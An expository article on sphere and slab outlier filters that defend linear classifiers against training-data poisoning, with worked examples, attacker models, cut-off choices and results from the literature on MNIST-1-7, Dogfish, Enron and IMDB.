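# Sphere and slab defenses against poisoning of linear classifiers

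## Poisoned training data and the idea of removing outliers

Sphere and slab defenses are two filters that a defender can apply to training data before fitting a linear classifier. They are meant to limit the harm from data poisoning, in which an attacker adds examples to a training set so that the model trained on it performs badly. The sphere filter removes points that are far from the average of their class. The slab filter also removes points far from their class average, but it measures distance only along the line joining the averages of the two classes.

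Poisoning is a threat because much training data comes from strangers. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that an attacker can add data to a system that learns from its users just by opening an account. Spam filtering is the standard example. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, describe spammers who pad their messages with harmless words. A filter trained on those messages has more trouble telling spam from ordinary mail.

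### One bad point against a hundred good ones

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, in this case two, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or word counts, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A linear classifier has a weight for each number, collected in a vector θ, and computes the weighted sum ⟨θ, x⟩. It assigns the label +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The inputs whose sum is zero form the boundary between the classes, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three.

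Training means choosing θ. A support vector machine is a linear classifier whose weights minimise the total hinge loss over the training set, where the hinge loss on one point is

max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩).

The product y⟨θ, x⟩ is positive when the classifier labels the point correctly. The hinge loss is zero when this product is at least 1, and it grows linearly without limit as the product falls below 1. Test error, the share of fresh clean examples that the trained classifier labels wrongly, counts every mistake equally. Hinge loss is vulnerable to poisoning because it gives more weight to worse mistakes, and the attacker can choose how bad the worst one is.

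A simple example has a hundred clean points with a single feature, fifty at x = 1 with label +1 and fifty at x = −1 with label −1. The weight θ = 1 fits them perfectly. An attacker then adds one point at x = 1,000 with label −1.

| Weight θ | Loss on the 100 clean points | Loss on the added point | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| −0.001 | 100.1 | 0 | 100.1 |

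The total is lowest at θ = −0.001, which has the wrong sign, so the trained classifier gets the added point right and all hundred clean points wrong. Many support vector machines also have a constant term, which means the boundary need not pass through the origin. Including that term doesn't fix the problem, because the best fit then labels everything −1 and misclassifies the whole positive class. A penalty on large weights, which most practical versions include, doesn't help either, because the bad weight is tiny.

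This happens because any point with a loss above zero pulls on θ in proportion to its x. The hundred clean points, each at distance 1 from the origin, pull with a combined strength of 100, while the added point pulls the other way with a strength of 1,000. At x = 50, its pull would have been too weak to overturn θ = 1. If a filter removed every point beyond x = 3, the attacker would need 34 copies of the bad point at x = 3 to get the same reversal. An attacker can make up for a shorter distance by adding more points, and an outlier filter works by capping the distance.

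The toy case is contrived, but the weakness is general. Park, Weimer and Lee (2017), in *Resilient Linear Classification*, proved that for support vector machines, logistic regression and any other linear method with a convex loss, there are training sets on which tampering with a single point makes the classifier get an entire class wrong. (With a convex loss, a fit that no small change can improve is the best fit overall.) They also showed that a classifier trained to minimise the number of mistakes does not have this weakness to a single point. But finding that classifier is a much harder optimisation problem, with a yes-or-no variable for every training point. People use the hinge loss because it is easy to minimise, but it leaves the classifier exposed to far-away points.

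The effect is milder on real data. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained linear classifiers on 100 images of handwritten digits, then added an image from one class with the other class's label. They adjusted its pixels step by step in whatever direction raised the error most. In the runs they displayed, that single image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. One point carries a lot of weight among only 100 training images, so these figures would not carry over to a set of thousands. Their two-dimensional test with artificial data may be more informative. They had to confine the attack point to a box, and with a linear classifier the point moved straight to the corner, because the damage kept growing with distance.

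### What the attacker may do

Steinhardt and colleagues modeled poisoning as a game between an attacker and a defender, and Suya and colleagues kept essentially the same rules six years later. The game starts with a clean training set of n points, drawn at random from the population on which the classifier will later be tested. The attacker studies this set and adds εn points with any features and any labels. The defender receives the combined set without being told which points were added, filters it, and trains a classifier on what remains. The classifier is then tested on fresh clean examples, and the attacker wants its error on them to be as high as possible.

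The attack budget ε is the ratio of poisoned points to clean points, so it is larger than the poisoned fraction of the data the defender receives. That fraction is 0.3/1.3, or about 23%, when ε = 0.3, and about 2.9% when ε = 0.03.

The attacker can add points but cannot edit or delete existing ones. Steinhardt and colleagues argue that this is realistic because systems constantly take in new reviews, feedback and insurance claims, whereas changing stored records requires breaking into the system. Other work drops this restriction. Park and colleagues consider a hospital data centre where an intruder can alter the readings from a few vulnerable devices. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only change the labels of existing points and who targets the classification of one chosen test point. Results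 about sphere and slab filters do not transfer to either setting without further argument.

Steinhardt and colleagues use the term "indiscriminate availability attack" for an attack meant to raise a classifier's overall error, following the taxonomy in *The Security of Machine Learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010). Like a denial-of-service attack on a website, it aims to make the system useless for everybody. Many real attackers would want something narrower, such as getting one particular email past the filter, and Suya and colleagues concede that narrower goals may be more realistic. The broad goal attracts researchers because it tests the learning method itself.

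The most generous rule lets the attacker see every clean training point and know the training method and the filter. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021), in *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses*, also give the attacker the test set. No spammer has all this information. The assumption follows a principle of cryptography that Steinhardt and colleagues trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883: a system should stay secure when the enemy knows how it works, because secrets leak and a determined attacker can often reconstruct them. Biggio and colleagues add that an attacker without the real training data could collect a substitute set from the same source.

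If a filter withstands an attacker who knows everything, it also withstands one who knows less and has the same budget. But a less informed attacker might not be able to beat a filter that fails this test.

### Training only on what falls inside a feasible set

The obvious response to the example with x = 1,000 is to remove the point. Security researchers call this data sanitization, and the idea is older than any attack on support vector machines. It comes from network monitoring, where a sensor learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the sensor learns to treat the attack as normal.

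In 2008 Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, developed a remedy that the group had introduced a year earlier in a workshop paper, *Data Sanitization*. They split about 500 hours of traffic into slices of three to five hours, trained a small model on each slice, and used the models' votes to screen every packet. Before the final training, they removed packets that too many models classified as abnormal. The average detection rate rose fivefold. The scheme uses no class averages or distances. It relies on any given attack appearing in only a few slices, and Cretu and colleagues acknowledged that an attack which persists through most of the training data breaks that assumption. To address this, they proposed that several sites share their findings.

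For classifiers, the general form is simple to write down. The defender fixes a feasible set F, which contains every labelled point that the filters, and any rules on valid inputs, would let through. Training then uses only the received points that fall in F:

θ̂ = the θ that minimises the sum of max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩) over all received points (x, y) in F.

F is a set of labelled points, so the same x can be acceptable with one label and unacceptable with the other. For example, an email full of casino offers may be acceptable if it is labelled spam but suspicious if it is labelled ordinary mail. In practice, a filter scores each point by how odd it looks and keeps the point if the score is no higher than a cut-off. The sphere and slab filters differ only in how they calculate the score.

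Koh and colleagues' intuition is that poison resembling clean data will not do much to the model, so an attacker has to put it somewhere unusual, where a filter can catch it. In the extreme case from the toy example, an added point at x = −1 with label −1 does no harm at all. Poison between these extremes is harder to stop, because the filter only removes unusual points, including clean ones, and leaves the attacker free to use every location that remains. How well the filter works therefore depends on how much damage εn points can do from inside F, which is determined by geometry and can vary greatly between datasets.

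It also depends on where F comes from. Steinhardt and colleagues separate two cases. The first is a fixed defense, in which the attacker's points have no influence on F. One example is a list of permitted words for text documents. Another is a filter built on the true class centroids. A class centroid is the average feature vector of the examples with one label, and it is "true" if the attacker cannot influence it. A defender seldom knows the true centroids, and the literature calls one who does an oracle. Oracles are still useful to study, because an attacker who can get past one is also a threat to real defenders, who know less.

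In a data-dependent defense, the defender computes F from the training data as received, including the poison. Anyone can do this because it requires only the data, but the attacker's points then both distort the classifier and shift the averages used to decide which points are outliers. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning image data, still groups filters by what the defender is assumed to know already.

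Steinhardt and colleagues named the sphere and slab defenses and made them the test case for both situations. (The sphere filter has other names, including Koh and colleagues' "L2 defense.") Both filters are simple, and the 2017 paper did not present them as final solutions. Steinhardt and colleagues objected that researchers had proposed defenses against particular attacks but had tested few of them against an attacker who was trying to evade them. The simple geometry of the two filters made it possible to study the worst that any attack could achieve, including attacks nobody had thought of yet.

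### The four datasets

Nearly all the evidence on these filters comes from four two-class datasets. MNIST-1-7 contains handwritten 1s and 7s. Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, and its features are the outputs of Inception-v3, a neural network for images, instead of raw pixels. Enron contains spam and legitimate email, and IMDB contains positive and negative reviews. Both text datasets represent each document by its word counts.

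| Dataset | Clean training points (n) | Dimension | Rules on valid inputs | Clean test error | Points added at ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | each value between 0 and 1 | 0.7% | 390 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | none | 1.3% | 54 |
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,116 | whole numbers, 0 or more | 2.9% | 124 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | whole numbers, 0 or more | 11.9% | 750 |

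The error rates come from Koh and colleagues and are for a support vector machine trained on clean data alone. The table takes Enron's dimension from the preprint of the same paper; Steinhardt and colleagues give 5,166, but the difference is too small to affect anything. MNIST-1-7 has about 17 training points per dimension, while IMDB has more than three dimensions per training point, and most of its words give little indication of whether the reviewer liked the film.

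The input rules also act as a filter. A pixel cannot be brighter than 1, so nobody can submit a digit at x = 1,000. Steinhardt and colleagues ignored this rule in their image experiments for simplicity. Their attacker therefore had more freedom than a real one would, which makes any resistance they found on MNIST-1-7 a conservative estimate. On the text data, they required inputs to be whole numbers when building attacks.

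Some of that resistance comes from the data rather than from any defense. Suya and colleagues ran the strongest known attacks against linear support vector machines at ε = 0.03, with no outlier filter and only the rules on valid inputs. Test error rose by less than 4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7, about 9 on Dogfish, and more than 30 on Enron. They argue that a dataset resists poisoning when its classes are tight and well separated and the attacker can place points only in a small region. A filter can shrink that region, but it can't increase the separation between the classes.

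## How the sphere and slab filters judge a training point

The sphere and slab filters both compare a training point with the class centroids. Let μ₊ be the centroid of the points labelled +1 and μ₋ the centroid of the points labelled −1. For a point (x, y), μ_y is the centroid of the class that matches its label, and μ₋y is the centroid of the other class. Assume for now that these are the true centroids. Steinhardt and colleagues define the sphere filter as keeping a point if

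‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y,

and the slab filter as keeping it if

|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ₋y⟩| ≤ s_y.

The left side of each inequality is the point's score, and r_y and s_y are the cut-offs. Each class can have its own cut-offs, which defenders usually set at a percentile of that class's scores.

The sphere score is the straight-line distance from x to its class centroid, μ_y. The slab score is the absolute value of the inner product between the point's offset from μ_y and the difference between the two centroids. This equals the distance between x and μ_y measured along the line through the centroids, multiplied by the gap ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖. Dividing the score by the gap gives an ordinary distance. The gap is the same for every point, so it doesn't affect which points score highest, but it makes slab cut-offs hard to compare across datasets. Rescaling all the features by a factor of 10 multiplies sphere scores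 by 10 and slab scores by 100.

The sphere filter keeps the training points inside a ball around each centroid. The slab filter keeps those between two parallel planes perpendicular to the line through the two centroids. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) calls the layer between the planes a "disc" and calls μ₊ − μ₋, the difference between the centroids, the "defense direction". The layer is thin in that direction and unbounded in every direction perpendicular to it.

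### An example in two dimensions

In this example, the centroids are μ₊ = (2, 0) and μ₋ = (−2, 0), and both classes use a sphere radius of r = 3 and a slab threshold of s = 6. The centroids are 4 apart, so the slab filter allows a point to be up to 6/4 = 1.5 from its class centroid along the horizontal axis. A point labelled +1 passes the sphere filter if it lies within 3 of (2, 0), and it passes the slab filter if its first coordinate is between 0.5 and 3.5.

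| Point labelled +1 | Sphere score (cut-off 3) | Slab score (cut-off 6) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.9, 0) | 2.9 | 11.6 | passes the sphere, fails the slab |
| (2, 3.5) | 3.5 | 0 | fails the sphere, passes the slab |
| (2, 2.9) | 2.9 | 0 | passes both |
| (0.5, 2.5) | 2.92 | 6 | passes both, just |

The sphere filter gives the points (−0.9, 0) and (2, 2.9) the same score because they are equally far from their centroid and the score treats all directions equally. However, they would affect a classifier very differently. The sensible boundary here is the vertical line halfway between the centroids. The point (−0.9, 0) is on the wrong side of that line, among the negatives, and pulls the boundary in the wrong direction, while (2, 2.9) is well within the positive side.

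With both filters on, every surviving point labelled +1 has a first coordinate of at least 0.5, and every surviving point labelled −1 has a first coordinate of at most −0.5. The sensible boundary, with weights θ = (2, 0), therefore has zero hinge loss on all the surviving data, however many poisoned points the attacker's budget allows. The attacker can still tilt the boundary. If training penalises large weights, putting some weight on the second feature fits a poisoned point at (0.5, 2.5) with label +1 at a smaller penalty than raising the weight on the first.

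This protection works only if the slab cut-off is small compared with the gap. The midpoint between the centroids has a slab score of half the squared gap, which is 8 in the example. A cut-off above 8 would let points labelled +1 cross to the negative side. If the two classes overlap a lot, a defender who wants to keep most of the clean data has to set the cut-off that high. Steinhardt and colleagues plotted both filters on real data and found that they leave an attacker little room in MNIST-1-7, where the classes are well separated, but hardly constrain the attacker in IMDB, where the centroids are close together.

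### Why the filters work better together

The slab filter ignores movement perpendicular to the centroid line because the inner product of two perpendicular vectors is zero. In the example, (2, 2.9), (2, −2.9) and (2, 1,000) all have a slab score of 0. With d features, the slab filter checks one direction and ignores the other d − 1. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh and colleagues describe the sphere filter as treating all dimensions equally and the slab filter as treating only the line between the centroids as relevant.

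The slab filter measures distance only along the centroid line, but a good classifier often uses other directions too. Suppose that within each class the second feature tends to rise and fall with the first. The second feature is then useful even though its average is the same in both classes, because subtracting some of it cancels part of the noise in the first. The best classifier therefore gives it a negative weight. An attacker facing only the slab filter could add a point at (2, 1,000) with label +1. Any sizeable negative weight on the second feature would give that point a very large loss, so training would shrink the weight to almost nothing. This point has the same effect as the far-away point in the one-feature example, but the slab filter misses it because it lies far away along the second feature, where the filter doesn't measure distance.

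The sphere filter removes that point, and the slab filter removes (−0.9, 0). Steinhardt and colleagues therefore define the feasible set as the points that pass both. Koh and colleagues run the filters separately, as do Wang and colleagues, which makes the filters easier to compare.

For each label, the region that either filter keeps is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region also lies in it. The region that passes both filters is the overlap of two convex regions, so it is convex too. This makes the filters easy to analyse. For a given classifier θ, the most damaging point an attacker can add is the allowed point with the lowest y⟨θ, x⟩. Standard software can find it by minimising a linear function over a ball cut by two planes, even with thousands of features. Convexity also helps the attacker. If two poisoned points have the same label and both have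 a hinge loss above zero, moving both to their midpoint leaves their combined loss and their average unchanged, and the midpoint is still allowed. An attacker can therefore place many copies at a few points without weakening the attack on that classifier.

### What happens to the sphere in high dimension

With hundreds of features, a radius large enough to keep the clean data also leaves an attacker a lot of room to place poisoned points, even though a radius of 3 looks like a tight limit in two dimensions.

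The standard way to show this uses an isotropic Gaussian class, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Each of its d features varies independently around the centroid with standard deviation 1. The squared distance from a point to the centroid is the sum of d squared deviations, each averaging 1, so it averages d, and the distance itself is about √d. The standard deviation of the distance is only about 0.7 whatever the dimension, so nearly all the points lie in a thin shell. *CFOF* (2019), a work on anomaly detection, describes such points as spread around the surface of a sphere, with almost none near the middle.

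A sphere filter has to keep that shell, or it throws away the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain how an attacker can exploit this. Place each poisoned point at distance √d from the centroid, with all of them in the same direction. Each one is then no farther out than an ordinary point, so it passes. If the poisoned points are a share α of the class, they move its mean by

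α × √d.

For α = 0.03, the results at the dimensions of two of the standard datasets are:

- with d = 784, as in MNIST-1-7, √d = 28 and the mean moves by 0.84;
- with d = 89,527, as in IMDB, √d ≈ 299 and the mean moves by about 9.0.

The unit is the standard deviation of one feature. In the larger case, 3% of the points shift the average by nine standard deviations, which is farther than a clean point would stray in any single direction.

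Here α is the poisoned share of one class, not the attack budget ε. If an attacker with ε = 0.03 puts every poisoned point into one of two equally large classes, α is 0.03/0.53, or about 5.7%, and the shift nearly doubles.

The sphere filter can miss a point that is extreme in one direction because it scores only total distance. An ordinary point reaches a distance of 28 by being off by about 1 in each of 784 features, some up and some down. A poisoned point that is off by 28 in a single direction gets the same score. Anyone who knew that direction could find the poison at once by projecting the data onto it, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the direction may not be obvious until one projects the data.

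Tightening the sphere's cut-off does not help much. With d = 784, a radius of 29 keeps about 92% of a clean Gaussian class, and a radius of 27 keeps only about 8%. Reducing the radius from 29 to 27 would remove most of the clean data, but the maximum distance between a poisoned point and the class center would shrink by only 7%.

Diakonikolas and Kane point out that the defender doesn't need to catch every poisoned point. If the attacker scatters points at distance √d in random directions, they may be impossible to tell from clean ones, but their effects on the mean largely cancel. Only points that shift the mean in the same direction matter, and together they raise the variance in that direction, from 1 to about 24 in the case with d = 784 and α = 0.03. Newer estimators of the mean avoid the √d problem by checking for this excess variance.

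Removing distant points is still useful as a first step. The algorithm in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) begins with naive pruning, which prepares the data for the main procedure by discarding any point that is much more than √d away from too many of the others. Under the paper's assumptions on the clean data, this removes no clean points and leaves only points within roughly √d of the mean, up to a logarithmic factor.

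Real data are not isotropic, so 0.84 and 9.0 do not predict results for MNIST-1-7 and IMDB. Pixels at the edge of a digit image are nearly always black and contribute almost no variance, and neighbouring pixels tend to change together. Most of IMDB's 89,527 words appear in few reviews. The typical distance from the centroid is roughly the square root of the sum of the feature variances, which can be far less than √d. The rules on valid inputs also restrict the attacker. But the radius still has to cover the total spread over all features, and an attacker can still use the whole radius in one direction.

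### How the slab limits the damage along the centroid line

Useless features weaken the sphere but not the slab. Suppose we add 782 features with the same mean in both classes to the two-dimensional example, and every feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The centroids are still 4 units apart, but the sphere's cut-off has to rise from 3 to about 29. An attacker can now take a point labelled +1 at the positive centroid and move it 29 units toward the negative centroid, which puts it 25 units past the negative centroid.

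The slab score of that point is 4 × 29 = 116, far above the cut-off of 6. The slab filter uses only one direction, and the new features contribute nothing to it, so clean points score no higher than before. The same cut-off keeps about 87% of the clean class with either 2 or 784 features. The slab filter still blocks the most harmful move, but the attacker can go nearly 29 units in any direction at right angles to the filter's direction, where the slab score stays at 0. Steinhardt and colleagues similarly attribute IMDB's vulnerability to its many irrelevant features, which make the feasible set larger without pushing the classes farther apart.

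Wang and colleagues compared the filters in online learning, where the classifier updates its weights after each new example instead of fitting all the data at once. They computed the centroids from a clean set that the attacker could not alter. The main question in their analysis is whether the region of points a filter keeps contains the origin. If it does, the filter allows points in the directions the attacker needs to steer the weights, and a simple attack can bring the classifier close to a chosen target with few points.

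In the two-dimensional example, the origin is 2 away from each centroid, so the sphere with r = 3 contains it. Its slab score is 8, so the slab with s = 6 excludes it. Every point that passes this slab, whatever its label, pushes up the weight on the first feature. If the classifier starts from zero weights, no number of poisoned points can therefore make that weight negative.

Wang and colleagues tested the defenses on breast cancer records with 9 features, MNIST-1-7, photographs of bags and sandals, and a version of the IMDB reviews compressed to 100 features. The attacker added between 80 and 200 points and tried to turn the classifier into its exact opposite. The slab resisted the attack over the widest range of cut-offs, including some that kept 70% to 80% of the clean examples. A limit on the length of x, which uses no centroids, was the weakest defense.

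Reversing a classifier means pushing it back roughly along the centroid line, so this goal suited the slab filter. That concern applies less to a second set of experiments, in which the attacker controlled 10% of the examples, at positions fixed in advance, and tried to cause as many mistakes as possible while the classifier was learning. The slab was again the most effective filter on all four datasets. The sphere did better than the plain length limit on every dataset except IMDB.

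### Flagging points that are too near the other class

A more recent filter reverses the sphere rule by removing points that lie too close to the centroid of the opposite class. It targets beta poisoning, an attack that *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) introduced to damage linear classifiers with little computation.

Beta poisoning never trains the classifier, whereas most strong attacks retrain it repeatedly to search for the best poisoned point. The attacker picks a class to attack, finds where its examples are densest, and adds points there with the other class's label. The data are then no longer linearly separable, meaning that no straight boundary can classify every training point correctly. To build a poisoned point, the attack mixes a small random set of examples from the attacked class in proportions β₁, β₂ and so on, which give it its name. It adjusts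 the proportions step by step until the estimated density at the mixed point stops rising. About 15 examples were enough for MNIST digits, so the search covered 15 numbers instead of 784 pixels.

Cinà and colleagues tested beta poisoning on support vector machines and logistic regression, using pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The attack did about as much damage as slower attacks, and sometimes more when the classifier had only a weak penalty on large weights. Making 100 poisoned digits against a support vector machine took about 11 seconds, compared with 123 to 168 seconds for the attack of Biggio and colleagues. The difference was largest for logistic regression on CIFAR-10, where the older method took up to five hours and beta poisoning less than 9 seconds. Beta poisoning seems to be a problem mainly for linear models. In *Beta poisoning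 attacks against machine learning models*, Gürsoy, Kara and Köprücü (2022) found it ineffective against neural networks.

Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, noticed that the poisoned points cluster near the mean of the attacked class. In one of their four defenses, the Mean Distance Threshold, the defender computes that mean from the training data as received, then measures how far each point with the other label is from it. Any of these points closer than a threshold τ counts as poison. Because the poisoned points carry the other class's label, they shift that class's mean but not the attacked class's mean.

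The tests of the rule used 20% poison on MNIST 4s against 6s and on CIFAR-10 airplanes against ships, with results averaged over five runs. On both datasets, with τ between 5 and 7, the rule found every poisoned point and flagged no clean ones. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-100, which has more varied images, its accuracy was 0.994 and its F1 score was 0.983. The F1 score combines the share of poison caught with the share of flags that were correct. The rule missed some of the poison when τ was smaller and flagged clean points when it was larger, and on MNIST the results got sharply worse once τ was too large.

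These numbers probably overstate how well the rule would work in practice. Gulciftci and Gursoy picked the threshold that gave the best accuracy, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing which points are poison. The rule also assumes the defender knows which class is under attack. They tested the rule only against beta poisoning as originally designed, and left attacks built to evade the rule for future work.

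Gulciftci and Gursoy did not compare their rule with the slab filter, but the two-dimensional example shows how the slab filter would handle the same poison. If the positives are under attack, a perfectly placed poisoned point sits at (2, 0) with label −1. Its offset from the centroid of its labeled class is (4, 0), so its slab score is 4 × 4 = 16, well above the cut-off of 6. In general, a point on the other class's centroid has a slab score equal to the squared distance between the centroids, twice the score of the midpoint. The sphere filter would also remove the point at (2, 0), since its distance of 4 is above 3. But with the 782 useless features added and the radius raised to 29, the sphere filter would keep the point, and its slab score would still be 16.

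With the extra features, an attacker may also be able to get around the 2025 rule by labelling ordinary positive examples −1. In that 784-dimensional version, clean points from both classes are about 28 from either centroid, so a poisoned point close to one is easy to detect. The mislabelled positives would also be about 28 from the positive mean, so the Mean Distance Threshold could not remove them without removing the clean negatives as well. The slab filter with a cut-off of 6 would let through only about 0.6% of them, but it needs both centroids to be accurate, and the mislabelled points shift the negative centroid.

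## Choosing the cut-offs

The defender must choose two cut-offs for each class, r_y for the sphere and s_y for the slab. These are hard to pick directly because a reasonable radius depends on the number of features, and both cut-offs depend on how the features are scaled. Defenders therefore usually decide what share of the data to remove and calculate the cut-offs from that. To remove 5%, the defender scores every point in each class and sets that class's cut-off at the 95th percentile of its scores.

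Setting each class's cut-off at the same percentile removes the same share of points from both classes. If one class is more varied than the other, a single radius for both would remove mostly points from the more varied class. On Enron, where 30% of the 4,137 training emails are spam, filtering out 5% of each class removes about 62 spam messages and 145 legitimate ones.

### Thirty percent and five percent

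The literature has two main settings for the cut-offs. When Steinhardt and colleagues defined the filters, they used removing 30% of the data as an example, and they plotted their oracle filters with cut-offs at the 70th percentile of the clean data. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh and colleagues removed 5% of each class. They fitted the filters to the clean and poisoned data together and used attack budgets of up to 3%.

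The two settings differ in strictness and in what they hold fixed. If the defender uses a percentile of the clean data, the cut-off is fixed before the attacker acts. If the attacker then adds a thousand points beyond it, the filter removes all of them, along with the usual 30% of clean points. If the defender instead uses a percentile of the received data, the number of points to remove is fixed, and the cut-off shifts to remove that many. The first method requires clean data that the defender can tell apart from the poison.

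The 30% figure is also ambiguous when both filters are used. If each filter alone keeps 70% of the clean data, the pair keeps between 40% and 70%, depending on how much the points they remove overlap. It would keep 49% if the two scores were independent. If each filter removes only 5%, the ambiguity hardly matters, because the pair keeps at least 90%.

### How much poison a removal rate can catch

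When the defender removes a fixed share of the received data, that share limits how much poison the filter can remove, however well it ranks the points. If an attacker with a budget of ε = 0.03 puts every poisoned point in one of two equally large classes, those points make up about 5.7% of that class. Removing 5% of the class then leaves some of them in, even if every poisoned point scores higher than every clean one.

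The attacker's budget on MNIST-1-7 is 390 points. If the two digits were equally common, the poisoned class would have about 6,890 points and the filter would remove about 345 of them. At least 45 poisoned points would remain, and the filter would not limit their distance from the centroid. If the attacker put all 390 points at one spot a million units from the centroid, those points would have the top 5.7% of the scores, so the 95th percentile would be a million. A filter that keeps every point scoring at or below the cut-off would then keep all 390. On real images, the rules on valid pixels would prevent this.

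In general, if a class makes up a share π of the clean data and the defender removes a share p of that class as received, a perfect ranking can remove all the poison only when

ε ≤ πp / (1 − p).

| Share removed from each class | Largest ε, balanced classes | Largest ε, poison labelled as spam on Enron |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 21.4% | 12.9% |

The table assumes that all the poison has one label. Koh and colleagues split it between the labels in inverse proportion to the size of the classes. With balanced classes and ε = 0.03, each class is 2.9% poison, and a 5% filter could in principle remove it all. On Enron, the same split puts about 87 of the 124 poisoned points in the smaller class, spam, where they make up 6.5% of the points. A 5% filter that removed only poison would leave about 21 of them.

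Real rankings are far from perfect, and an attacker who knows the filter can put the poison inside the cut-off. The filter then removes only clean points, which makes the poison a larger share of the training set. In the balanced example with ε = 0.03, removing 5% of the poisoned class raises the poison's share of that class from 5.7% to 6.0%, and removing 30% raises it to 8.1%. With ε = 0.3, the poison starts at 37.5% of the class, and removing 30% of the class leaves more poisoned points than clean ones. A stricter filter can still be worthwhile because it forces the poison closer to the centroid, where each point does less damage.

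An attacker can also use some points as decoys. Suppose a class has 10,000 clean points, and the attacker adds 300 useful poisoned points and 300 decoys placed extremely far out. A 5% filter removes 530 points, of which 300 are decoys and 230 are clean. The cut-off is then near the 98th percentile of the clean scores, whereas without the decoys it would be near the 95th. For a Gaussian class with 784 features, this increases the radius by less than 1%, so the attacker gains little from using half the poisoned points as decoys. Decoys would help more on data where a few clean points lie very far from the rest.

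### Which cut-offs stop poisoning in online learning

Wang and colleagues worked out which cut-offs let an attacker steer an online classifier quickly and which make a given target unreachable. They used logistic regression, a linear classifier whose training loss is a smooth curve with no sharp corner. After each example it changes its weights by

θ_new = θ + η · yx / (1 + exp(y⟨θ, x⟩)),

where the learning rate η sets the size of the steps. Each example pushes the weights in the direction yx, and the push is weak if the classifier already gets that example right by a wide margin. The centroids come from clean data. The attacker wants to bring the weights from their starting value θ₀ to a chosen target θ*, and can insert points anywhere in the stream.

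Poisoning is fast when each added point can remove at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the target. Getting twice as close then takes only a fixed number of extra points. For the sphere filter, Wang and colleagues proved that:

- poisoning is fast if r is larger than ‖μ₊‖ or ‖μ₋‖, because one of the two balls then contains the origin;
- no number of points reaches the target if the required change θ* − θ₀ works against both classes and r is no larger than the length of either centroid's projection on that change.

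A change works against both classes if it lowers ⟨θ, μ₊⟩ and raises ⟨θ, μ₋⟩, as reversing the classifier would. The conditions for the slab filter use two numbers,

a₊ = ⟨μ₊ − μ₋, μ₊⟩ and a₋ = ⟨μ₋ − μ₊, μ₋⟩.

Poisoning is fast if s is larger than |a₊| or |a₋|. It is impossible if a₊ and a₋ are both at least s, provided the target has less weight along μ₊ − μ₋ than both the starting weights and the weights learned from clean data.

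In the two-dimensional example, with centroids at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), an attacker who wants to reverse the classifier succeeds quickly if the sphere's radius r is above 2 and fails otherwise. For the slab, the threshold is s = 8. If every feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, the sphere with r = 2 keeps about 86% of the clean points and the slab with s = 8 keeps about 95%. After adding the 782 useless features, the slab still keeps 95%, but the sphere keeps essentially none. The slab does better than the sphere in the experiments mainly because it can block a reversal while keeping most of the clean points.

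The protection depends on where the origin is. The numbers a₊ and a₋ add up to the squared gap between the centroids, so a safe slab cut-off can be at most half the squared gap, and it can be that large only if the origin is midway between the centroids, measured along the centroid line. Moving the whole example 2 units to the right puts the negative centroid at the origin and makes a₋ zero, so any cut-off above zero allows fast poisoning. Wang and colleagues subtracted the overall average from their data before training, which puts the origin near the midpoint when the classes are about equal in size.

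For cut-offs that meet neither condition, any outcome is possible. One of the paper's examples has a single feature, a starting weight of 0.5, a target of 1 and a learning rate of 1. An attacker who can use any x up to 10 needs one point, at about 1.63. An attacker who can only use x = 10 needs at least 8 points, and one who can only use x = 20 needs at least 551. Distant points have little effect here because the classifier already classifies them correctly by a wide margin. The slab result also does not cover a target that keeps the weight along the centroid line and changes the others, so it gives no general guarantee against a rise in test error.

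### Testing the cut-offs on a poisoned stream

The experiments used the following amounts of data.

| Data | Features | Clean examples used for the centroids | Poisoned points in the reversal test | Stream length in the 10% poison test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records | 9 | 100 | 80 | 400 |
| MNIST-1-7 | 784 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bags and sandals | 784 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| IMDB, compressed | 100 | 5,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

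In the reversal test, Wang and colleagues tried ten cut-offs for each filter, at every tenth percentile of the clean stream from the 10th to the 100th. Attacks generally did better as the cut-off rose, as the theory predicts. But they failed at some tight cut-offs in the theory's fast range. An attack needs more points when the allowed points are shorter and the learning rate is smaller, and the attacker ran out. When the team raised the learning rate to 1, from between 0.01 and 0.05, attacks succeeded at those cut-offs too. They still failed at cut-offs in the theory's impossible range. A defender who tunes a filter by trial and error could therefore choose a cut-off that seems secure only because the classifier is learning slowly.

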